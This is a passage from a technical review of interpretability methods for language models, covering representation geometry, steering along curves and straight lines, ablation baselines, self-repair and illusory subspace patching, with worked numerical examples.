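Steering with one of these latents can be misleading, because adding more of a "Monday" latent moves the activation outwards from the circle rather than around it towards Tuesday. Different training runs may also divide the same curve at different places, which could explain why some latents found in one run don't reappear in another. To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues look for latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, because looking only for similar directions can miss a group.

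Ten latents covered all 150 values of the character count. One fired at roughly 35–55 characters and another at 45–65, and interpolating between two or three active latents approximated the curve well. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways, although some latents were also specific to certain line widths.

The ten latents are an accurate description, but they make the calculation look more complicated than it is. If the line width also had ten latents, describing one attention head would take a hundred connections between pairs of latents, whereas the geometric description needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. Automatic labels may not reveal the pattern either, since T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that they often miss what such latents do in counting.

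### Beliefs about a hidden state

In other cases, theory predicts the shape before anyone looks at the activations. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone tosses one of them repeatedly, switching to the other with 10% probability after each toss. An observer who starts with a 50% probability that the coin is A should raise it to 80% after one head, then lower it to 74% to account for a possible switch. A second head raises it to 92%, or 84% after accounting for another possible switch. An ideal predictor has to keep track of this probability, which is called its belief state.

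A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be represented as a point in a triangle. Each observation maps the set of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating this can produce a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated such a fractal for an artificial process and trained a transformer on the process's output. A linear map from the final residual stream to the plane produced a pattern that closely matched the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when the transformer's predictions were better.

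Researchers have since looked for beliefs in pretrained language models. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied predictions that follow a distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700. The activations for different means lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two means pushed the predictions far from any such distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

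### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison for four concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Moving from Monday to Thursday along the curve shifted the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas the straight line tended to make it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

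They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs deviated from it. They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow this second curve. The last two columns show how closely the resulting path and a straight line each matched the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Concept | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight line | Match, searched path | Match, straight line |
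|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The first comparison favours the curve because the curve was built to pass through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. A fairer comparison would be with a path of short straight steps from each day to the next. On a perfect circle, that path never comes closer to the centre than 0.90 of the radius, so it might do nearly as well. The reverse experiment is better evidence because the search started from the desired outputs, although the match for ages was weak.

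The method also works on a surface. When Llama read a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, the average activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's coordinates changed the row in the output and left the column nearly the same.

When a behaviour has no known order of values, researchers have less information about what shape its activations might form. *Why Steering Works* (2026) doesn't specify a shape and assumes only that a model loses ability as steering moves its activations further from natural ones. *Curveball Steering* (2026) learns curved paths from the data and reports better results than steering in a straight line.

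### Shapes that appear by themselves

Principal components can produce a circle even when the model has no circular variable. Suppose a model has seven perpendicular directions, one for each day of the week. The activation for each day has strength 1 along that day's direction and the directions of its two neighbours, perhaps because texts about Tuesday often mention Monday and Wednesday. The dot product is then 2 for neighbouring days, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. The first two principal components of these seven activations contain 84% of the variance and place the days in order on a perfect circle.

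Gurnee and colleagues explain that if the similarity of points on a loop depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components are sine and cosine waves. The first pair makes a circle, and later pairs add ripples. For a smooth sequence with two ends, such as ages, the components are similar waves and the first two usually form an arch. Engels and colleagues mention a similar earlier finding, a U-shape for the numbers from 0 to 100, which turned out to have no causal role.

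Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, so finding them in calendar order is unlikely to be luck. But this order only shows that neighbouring days have similar activations.

Fitting a predicted shape carries a different risk, which is that the map may be flexible enough to produce the shape whether or not it is there. The averages for the seven days usually span six dimensions, and a linear map from six dimensions can send them to any seven points in a plane, including a circle with the days in alphabetical order. Using five principal components reduces this freedom, but the map still has ten weights to fit fourteen coordinates. Researchers can check for this by refitting with shuffled days or by leaving some days out and predicting their positions. For character counts, predicting every second value is easy because its neighbours nearly determine it, so leaving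 out a whole range is a harder test. Non-linear maps need even more caution, since Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for matching a network to an algorithm allow too many claims about what the network represents.

Tests for belief states also need a comparison with an untrained network. After two coin tosses, with a possible switch of coins after each, the belief in coin A is 0.5 ± 0.13 ± 0.20, with a plus for each head and a minus for each tail. A linear map could therefore calculate the belief from activations that contain only the raw tosses. After three tosses, a weighted sum of the tosses still accounts for 97% of the variation in the belief, counting all eight sequences equally. An untrained transformer's activations retain some information about its inputs, so they might match part of the predicted shape even though the network has learned nothing about the process.

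Even a shape that passes these checks may not affect the model's output. Shafran and Geva found that a model's sensitivity at any one activation is concentrated in the equivalent of about 23–47 directions, depending on the model, and that these directions vary with the context. They moved activations only along straight lines, but moving them along a curve outside those directions should also have little effect in that context.

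### Seven states or a continuous ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between the days on the ring is meaningful. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's layer 2 activation around the ring in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The model's sensitivity to small changes also had seven low points, one at each day, which extended outwards like spokes. This pattern resembles the plateaus around natural activations in GPT-2.

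At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the output changed more smoothly. Few layers remain after it, so a gradual change in the activation leads almost directly to a gradual change in the probabilities. The smooth transitions are therefore weak evidence that the model has a continuous scale of days.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the ring of weekdays might represent time continuously, because "very early" moved a day towards the previous one and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's representation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long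 step off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

The gaps don't seem to represent uncertainty either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved activations inwards along one day's spoke, not around the ring. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift left seven separate clusters.

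The sensitivity results may be confounded, because each day has its own word in the vocabulary. Excluding the words for days from the output weakened the sevenfold pattern but didn't remove it. It's also uncertain whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. Weekdays have only seven values, so the results don't rule out continuous curves for colours or temperatures.

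## What ablating or steering a direction shows

Researchers can read a direction out of an activation with a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a fitted shape, but to find out whether the model uses that direction, they usually have to change the activation along it. The result depends on the value they substitute, and later layers can respond in ways that hide or exaggerate the effect.

### What to put in place of the removed value

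The ablation formula h − (v·h)v sets the measurement along v to zero. Suppose the measurement along a direction for grammatical number is 8 on singular sentences and 6 on plural ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Only the difference of 2 carries information about number, but zero ablation also removes the mean of 7, a constant that later layers may depend on. Mean ablation sets the measurement to 7, which removes the information but keeps the constant. Resample ablation replaces the measurement with the one from another input chosen at random, here 8 or 6.

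*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the usual argument for resampling, which is that zeros and averages move a model's activations too far from ones that can occur. But a resampled value can give the model false information instead of removing information, as when a plural value is put into a singular sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that researchers want to measure. Zeros and averages can mislead the model too, because later layers may respond badly to combinations of values that never occurred in training.

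Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that least damages the model's predictions on the task. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so if another method, such as mean ablation, does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about Mary and John like those in the supervised dictionary experiments. The last column gives the effect of optimal ablation as a share of each method's effect, for the median component.

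| Ablation | Replacement value | What the damage includes | Optimal effect as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loss of the information, plus misleading effects of removing the constant | 11% |
| Mean | The average | Loss of the information, plus misleading effects of a value that may fit no real input | 33% |
| Resample | The value from a random input | Loss of the information, plus false information | 18% |

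For a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from misleading the model, and the other two methods were worse. Patching from the same sentence with different names came much closer to optimal ablation, with a median ratio of 89%, but it requires researchers to write a matching sentence, which isn't always possible. These components were whole heads and MLP blocks, so the ratios may differ for single directions.

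Zero ablation is still useful for testing what happens when a component is completely missing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it on attention heads for this reason, after finding that mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses two small circuits to show that a component can be one without being the other. In the first, the output is correct only if components A and B both work. Corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one in a fully corrupted run does not repair it, because the other is still corrupted. In the second, either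 A or B is enough, so restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting only one does not break it.

Ablating one component at a time therefore misses redundant components, and restoring one at a time misses those that only work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise notes that restoration can identify a component as sufficient even though the model doesn't need it. BERT's subject-verb agreement in "The author that admires the teachers is happy" resembles the second circuit, since several words carry the subject's grammatical number. Ablating pairs would reveal two components that back each other up, but a thousand components have about 500,000 pairs.

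### Random edits and unrelated behaviour

Removing almost anything from a model can make it worse, so researchers compare the damage with that from removing a random part of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure the necessity of a set of components as

(accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / original accuracy

The random set has the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the chosen one. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% without the random set and to 20% without the chosen set, the necessity is (60 − 20)/90, or 0.44.

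The experiment covered six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the task's own components did more harm than removing random ones. But removing the components found for a different task did almost as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under the other. The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The comparison with random components showed that these blocks matter a lot, but not that they matter for any particular task. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, although few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

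A random control for ablation should remove the same number of dimensions as the original ablation, and one for steering should add a vector of the same length. For example, in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering along a learned direction raised Qwen2-7B's share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction lowered it by 0.8 points, and steering along a perpendicular one lowered it by 0.3.

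Random edits aren't always this harmless. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At a strength of 32, a random direction lowered the measured share of such events by 7.8 points. The learned direction gave shares 33.9 points above and 24.9 points below the random result, or about +26 and −33 points compared with no steering. The effect is clearly real, but its apparent size each way depends on whether the baseline is the random edit or no steering, and the study used only one random direction. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English under random edits.

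The comparison also depends on the removal method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated probe removal did less damage than random projections in two of three cases.

Beating a random direction is a fairly weak test of a steering direction. Shafran and Geva found that a step along a mean difference typically changed the output 90% more than an equal step in a random direction. A mean difference for the wrong concept would presumably beat a random direction too, so it is a harder and more informative control.

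Comparing a learned direction with random ones also doesn't show what else the learned direction changes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured many behaviours while steering one at a time in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a side effect. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed nine. Random directions moved the scores by about 0.007, far below the 0.10–0.12 that the experiment could reliably detect. Checking a few standard benchmarks may not be enough, since *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found steering settings that passed its benchmarks but harmed abilities those benchmarks didn't test.

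### When later layers seem to compensate

In the two-component circuit where either component is enough, both are active before ablation. Other components seem to do more only after researchers remove another. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. The models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have trained them to compensate for missing parts.

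Researchers measure self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect on a logit with its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit through the unembedding. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they remove the head and let later layers respond. If the direct effect is 5 and the total effect is 3, the rest of the model has apparently compensated for the other 2.

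*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, using the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, including some in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them.

The rescaling step before the unembedding can produce repair in the last layer. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Rescaling it to length 1 leaves the second part with length 0.8. If researchers remove the first part before this step, the second part has length 1 after rescaling, so its effect on the logits is 25% stronger even though nothing else in the model has responded to the removal.

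*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by first removing the main ones and then measuring the effect of further removals. It found eight on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. Adding them to the known circuit reduced the mismatch between the circuit's response to ablation and the full model's from 0.47 to 0.24. The paper describes them as a branch that becomes active after the main components are removed.

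### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for the ablation were already opposing the removed signal. Their opposition disappears with the signal, and an experiment that only turns the signal on or off can't distinguish this from a backup switching on.

They therefore vary the signal in steps. Take an input with measurement a, and a partner input of the opposite class with measurement a′. If m is the midpoint between them, replacing the measurement with v gives a dose of

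λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

At λ = 1, nothing changes; at λ = 0, the measurement no longer favours either class; and at λ = −1, it equals the partner's measurement.

In the number example, a singular sentence has a = 8 and a′ = 6, so inserting a value v gives a dose of λ = v − 7. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Resampling gives 1 or −1, so half the time it changes nothing and half the time it reverses the number. Zero ablation gives −7, which goes far past the plural value. For a plural sentence, zero ablation gives +7, which exaggerates the number the sentence already has. Mean ablation can also go wrong when a pair's values are close together and far from the average. With a = 8.2 and a′ = 7.8, inserting 7 gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses with magnitudes up to 5.1.

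Their experiments used statements that a model had to judge true or false, each with a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each of four chat models, one or two neurons, which they call the core, were responsible for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict at different doses to the core. They had chosen these directions because their output weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true" or "wrong". Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

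E(λ) = own + γλ

A direction with negative γ counteracts the core's signal. For example, with own = 0.5 and γ = −2, it contributes −1.5 in the normal run, +0.5 when the core's signal is removed and +2.5 when the signal is reversed. Anyone who measured only the first two values would mistake this for the direction compensating for the lost signal.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The rescaling step accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked. The size of γ was partly predictable from the weights alone, since directions whose input weights matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could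 affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

The gradual response is good evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal is nearly gone. The straight line is weaker evidence, because many smooth curves look straight over a short range. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and selected directions that write words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere. They say it would count against their account to find a component that has almost no coupling in the normal run and becomes active only after an ablation. Because three heads didn't follow the rule, something like this remains possible.

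The two accounts imply different readings of the same ablation, as in the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 5 and a total effect of 3. If a backup switched on when the head was ablated, the head was contributing 5, and the ablation understates its importance. If a counterweight always subtracts 2 in response to the head, the head's net contribution was 3, and the ablation measures it correctly.

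### States the model never produces

A dose of −7 produces an activation that no ordinary sentence would, and in a sense so does nearly every edit. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for realistic models, a randomly steered activation matches none that a prompt can produce, with probability 1. Because prompts are discrete and activation space is continuous, even a tiny, harmless edit would almost certainly miss every natural activation. How later layers respond to an edit therefore matters more than whether a prompt could produce the same activation.

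Even patching in values from real activations can produce an activation outside the natural range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They also measure this divergence in real models, for mean differences, sparse autoencoders and learned subspaces.

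A departure from natural activations is harmless if later layers ignore it. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W and the edit adds a vector u with Wu = 0, the result doesn't change. A harmful departure makes the model do something it never does on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that outputs class A if the sum of three units is positive. They add the difference between the mean activations of A and B to the activations of two B inputs.

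| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the output to A, as intended. The first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second works through a unit that natural A inputs also use. Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the edit depends on a hidden pathway is therefore true only of the first input. The same mean difference can produce the intended output on two inputs but work through a natural pathway on only one of them.

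They also add a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context to the network. With unit 3 active, a context signal of 0.8 is enough to change the output to C, though it would not do so in an unedited run. An edit that looks safe on one set of prompts may therefore have unwanted effects on another. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works.

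In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers could detect them. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The pathways did nothing on any test prompt but could activate under an intervention, and switching them off showed which successes depended on them.

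On the pronoun task, distance from natural activations was a poor way to identify successful interventions that used a planted pathway. Two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21–0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that these successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can change the answer after a small shift in activations, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

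A test using later layers worked better. It measured how much of each successful intervention's effect disappeared when later neurons were held within the ranges they take in natural runs with the same answer. The test had AUROCs of 0.82–1.00 when the pathways pushed single neurons outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

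In the unmodified models, no successful full patch depended mainly on neurons outside their natural range, and at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits did, even though some of those edits were up to five times the mean difference. This is reassuring about ordinary edits on these two tasks and on the Mary-and-John task. The result is little evidence about unusual combinations, because in the planted models the same test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on them.

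### Why the same direction works in one context and not another

Steering can also fail when the direction is a good one. Shafran and Geva explain why by calculating how a small edit changes the probability of a set of words. Let p be the model's output probabilities, and let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The probability of the concept is then the sum of rᵢpᵢ. A small edit v changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. Write δ for this change. The softmax turns it into a change in each probability:

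Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄), where δ̄ = Σ pⱼδⱼ

A word gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives

Σ rᵢpᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄) = Cov_p(r, δ)

which is the covariance of r and δ across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in concept probability ≈ σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

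The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, is largest when the concept's words are neither very unlikely nor almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the edit shifts the output towards those words over the alternatives.

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second expresses the concept. An edit that raises only the second word's logit, by 1 per unit, has δ = (0, 1, 0). Both standard deviations are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the correlation is 1, so the word's probability rises by 0.16 per unit to first order. A full unit adds 0.20 because the slope changes along the way. If the word's probability starts at 0.001, the same logit change raises it by only about 0.001 per unit. Capacity falls along with responsiveness here because both weight words by their probabilities, so the factors aren't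 completely separate.

The alignment can also be negative. With the original probabilities, suppose the edit raises the second word's logit by 1 but the first word's by 2. The probability-weighted average rise is 1.6, so the second word's probability falls at a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 per unit of the edit, even though its logit rises.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They steered along each concept's mean difference in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make the steering suppress the concept. This pattern follows from the algebra for small edits. The experiment adds evidence that it also holds for edits of a realistic size, and that all combinations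 of high and low factors occur in ordinary text.

The model's responsiveness limits what steering can do, and a better direction can't easily overcome that limit. While the model's writing stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words already in the top 2.5% of its predictions. Random directions showed the same pattern.

Alignment varied a great deal with context. For each context, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most promote a concept. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. In early layers, a direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the direction calculated for the context itself. In later layers, it had at most 40%.

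Steering towards "green" also had different effects at different words in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The output was most sensitive to edits at the final word, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at that earlier word had 3.2 times the first-order effect of steering at the final word. Someone who tested only the final word might have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

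The researchers used capacity to build what they call causal probes. They average the matrix

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

over many contexts and positions, where vᵀGv is the square of the capacity along v. They then train an ordinary linear probe but confine it to the 128 directions with the largest average capacity. Compared with unrestricted probes, this raised the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, for the small loss in detection accuracy reported earlier. The causal probes often only matched the mean difference, however, which is much simpler to compute. Their main value may be as evidence that ordinary probes put weight on directions that help with detection but have little effect on the output.

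### Do better labels mean better steering?

A latent with a clear label isn't necessarily useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's labels by how well a language model could use them to predict when latents fire. To score steering, they had another language model judge whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

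The two scores agreed only weakly. Kendall's coefficient, which compares the order of every pair of SAEs, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents, but was not clearly different from zero among those with 160 or more.

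Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its top word. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, on a scale up to 2. The coefficient relating label quality to steering fell to 0.08, which is compatible with no relation. They conclude that label quality and steering are least closely related among the latents that steer best.

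The evidence for that last conclusion is weaker than it seems. The steering score now covered only the selected latents, while the label score still covered the whole SAE, so the two were poorly matched. They also tried several selections and kept the best one for each SAE, which adds noise and makes the improvement look larger. Neither comparison tests whether the latents with better labels within one SAE steer better. The weak overall relation is still unsurprising, because a description of when a latent fires doesn't describe its effect on the output.

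### What a failure and a success each support

A model may use a direction even if ablating it changes nothing, as the bracket-sequence transformers illustrated. Researchers have to retrain probes to look for remaining copies of the information, and also rule out other components that compensate for the ablation, for example by ablating suspected backups together.

Failed steering is weaker evidence because the direction may matter at a different word, or the target words may be too unlikely in that context for any reasonable edit to produce them. It helps to repeat the test in contexts where the target words already have some probability, and to report changes in logits as well as probabilities.

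A successful ablation shows that the change affected later layers, but the effect may come from false information the ablation introduced or from the loss of a constant. Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to the direction in the expected way. To conclude that the model itself uses the direction this way, researchers need to find an effect at values that occur on real inputs and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

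The reversal of grammatical number in BERT meets most of these conditions, but Hao and Linzen used factors of up to 5. A factor of 5 leaves a component four times as large as the original, with the opposite sign, which is probably well beyond what a real plural sentence produces. A reversal at a factor of about 2 would be better evidence of how BERT normally chooses its verbs.

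## Patching learned subspaces and matching a model to a causal diagram

Ablation and steering can show that a model uses a direction, but a claim about the model's computation must also describe the intermediate steps correctly. To test such a claim, researchers draw the proposed algorithm as a diagram of variables and check whether changing part of an activation has the effect the diagram predicts. They usually have to learn which part to change, and a search that rewards large effects can find effects the model doesn't produce without intervention.

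### Telling two additions apart

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a + b + c. It might compute S = a + b and then S + c, or T = b + c and then a + T. These two causal diagrams give the same output for every input, so we can only tell them apart by intervening on an intermediate variable.

For example, the base input (1, 2, 3) sums to 6, and the source input (4, 0, 7) sums to 11. In the diagram with S, the source gives S = 4, and putting that value into the base run gives 4 + 3 = 7. In the diagram with T, the source gives T = 7, and the base run then gives 1 + 7 = 8. To test the diagram with S, researchers replace the part of the activation that they think carries S with its value from the source, and check whether the network outputs 7. Copying a whole layer would fail this test because the network would output 11.

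Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the patched network's output matches the diagram's. If it is 100% across all pairs of inputs and all combinations of variables, the diagram meets the condition for causal abstraction.

Many language tasks allow only a weaker test. When a variable has two values, such as singular and plural, the answer the diagram predicts after patching is often the source input's own answer. Any patch that pushes the output towards that answer then passes the test, whether or not the patched subspace carries the variable.

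### Learning the subspace

A variable in a diagram rarely corresponds to particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a small network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious diagram has one variable per pair for whether its objects match. Earlier research had found no set of neurons that behaved like these variables, but found the variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

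Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It keeps the network fixed and trains the perpendicular unit vectors that span the patched subspace. For each base and source, training adjusts the vectors to make the patched network more likely to give the output specified by the diagram. Researchers usually choose the number of vectors in advance, but a variant called boundless DAS learns this number too.

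Unlike a linear probe, DAS learns from effects on the output, so a large effect partly results from the training and is weaker evidence about the model.

### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a very small network. It maps an input x to the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Component h₁ is disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. Component h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

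Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 3. Their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), which differ by (2, 0, 2). The dot product of this difference with the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is √2, so patching along v adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0) to the base state. The new state is (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the source's, although h₃ hasn't changed.

| What is patched | New state | Output | Change |
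|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 | +2 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | +2 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| All of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| The whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | +2 |

The size of the patch comes from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, but half of the patch goes to h₂, which does. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 moves h₂ the other way and changes the output by −2. The two directions together span the h₁–h₂ plane, so the effects of patching both cancel and the output stays at 1.

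The patch along v gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. One can show that this accuracy is misleading by removing the disconnected part of v and patching along what remains, which here is the h₂ direction. The base and source have the same value along h₂, so this second patch changes nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but earlier research had found that it contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the model's preference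 for the correct name disappeared.

Patching the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%, while patching one direction found by DAS removed 46.7% of it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the DAS direction that lies in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%.

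A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 did much better on the corresponding check, where its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The researchers also tested how this direction affects the later heads, and they consider it faithful to the model's computation.

The illusion may also explain a puzzle about editing facts. Researchers had found that a simple edit to a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it. According to Makelov and colleagues, patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit could work through a dormant pathway.

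### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues doubt the alternative explanation that the MLP contains two real representations of the position whose effects normally cancel. If it were right, they argue, nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a pair.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that these effects can still be meaningful, and that the verdict depends on how one evaluates the patch and defines causality. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote their description of well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

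The small network partly supports this reply. If we rotate its hidden layer so that v becomes one of the coordinates, v carries x to the output just as h₃ did. We can then choose the other two coordinates so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that nothing in the arithmetic makes h₃ the real pathway and v the false one. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

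The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the experiment. Patching the DAS direction in layer 8 shows what the model would do if that MLP sent a signal about position. As evidence of whether the MLP sends such a signal on ordinary sentences, the −8% from patching the whole MLP is better than the 46.7%.

### When a part does more than the whole

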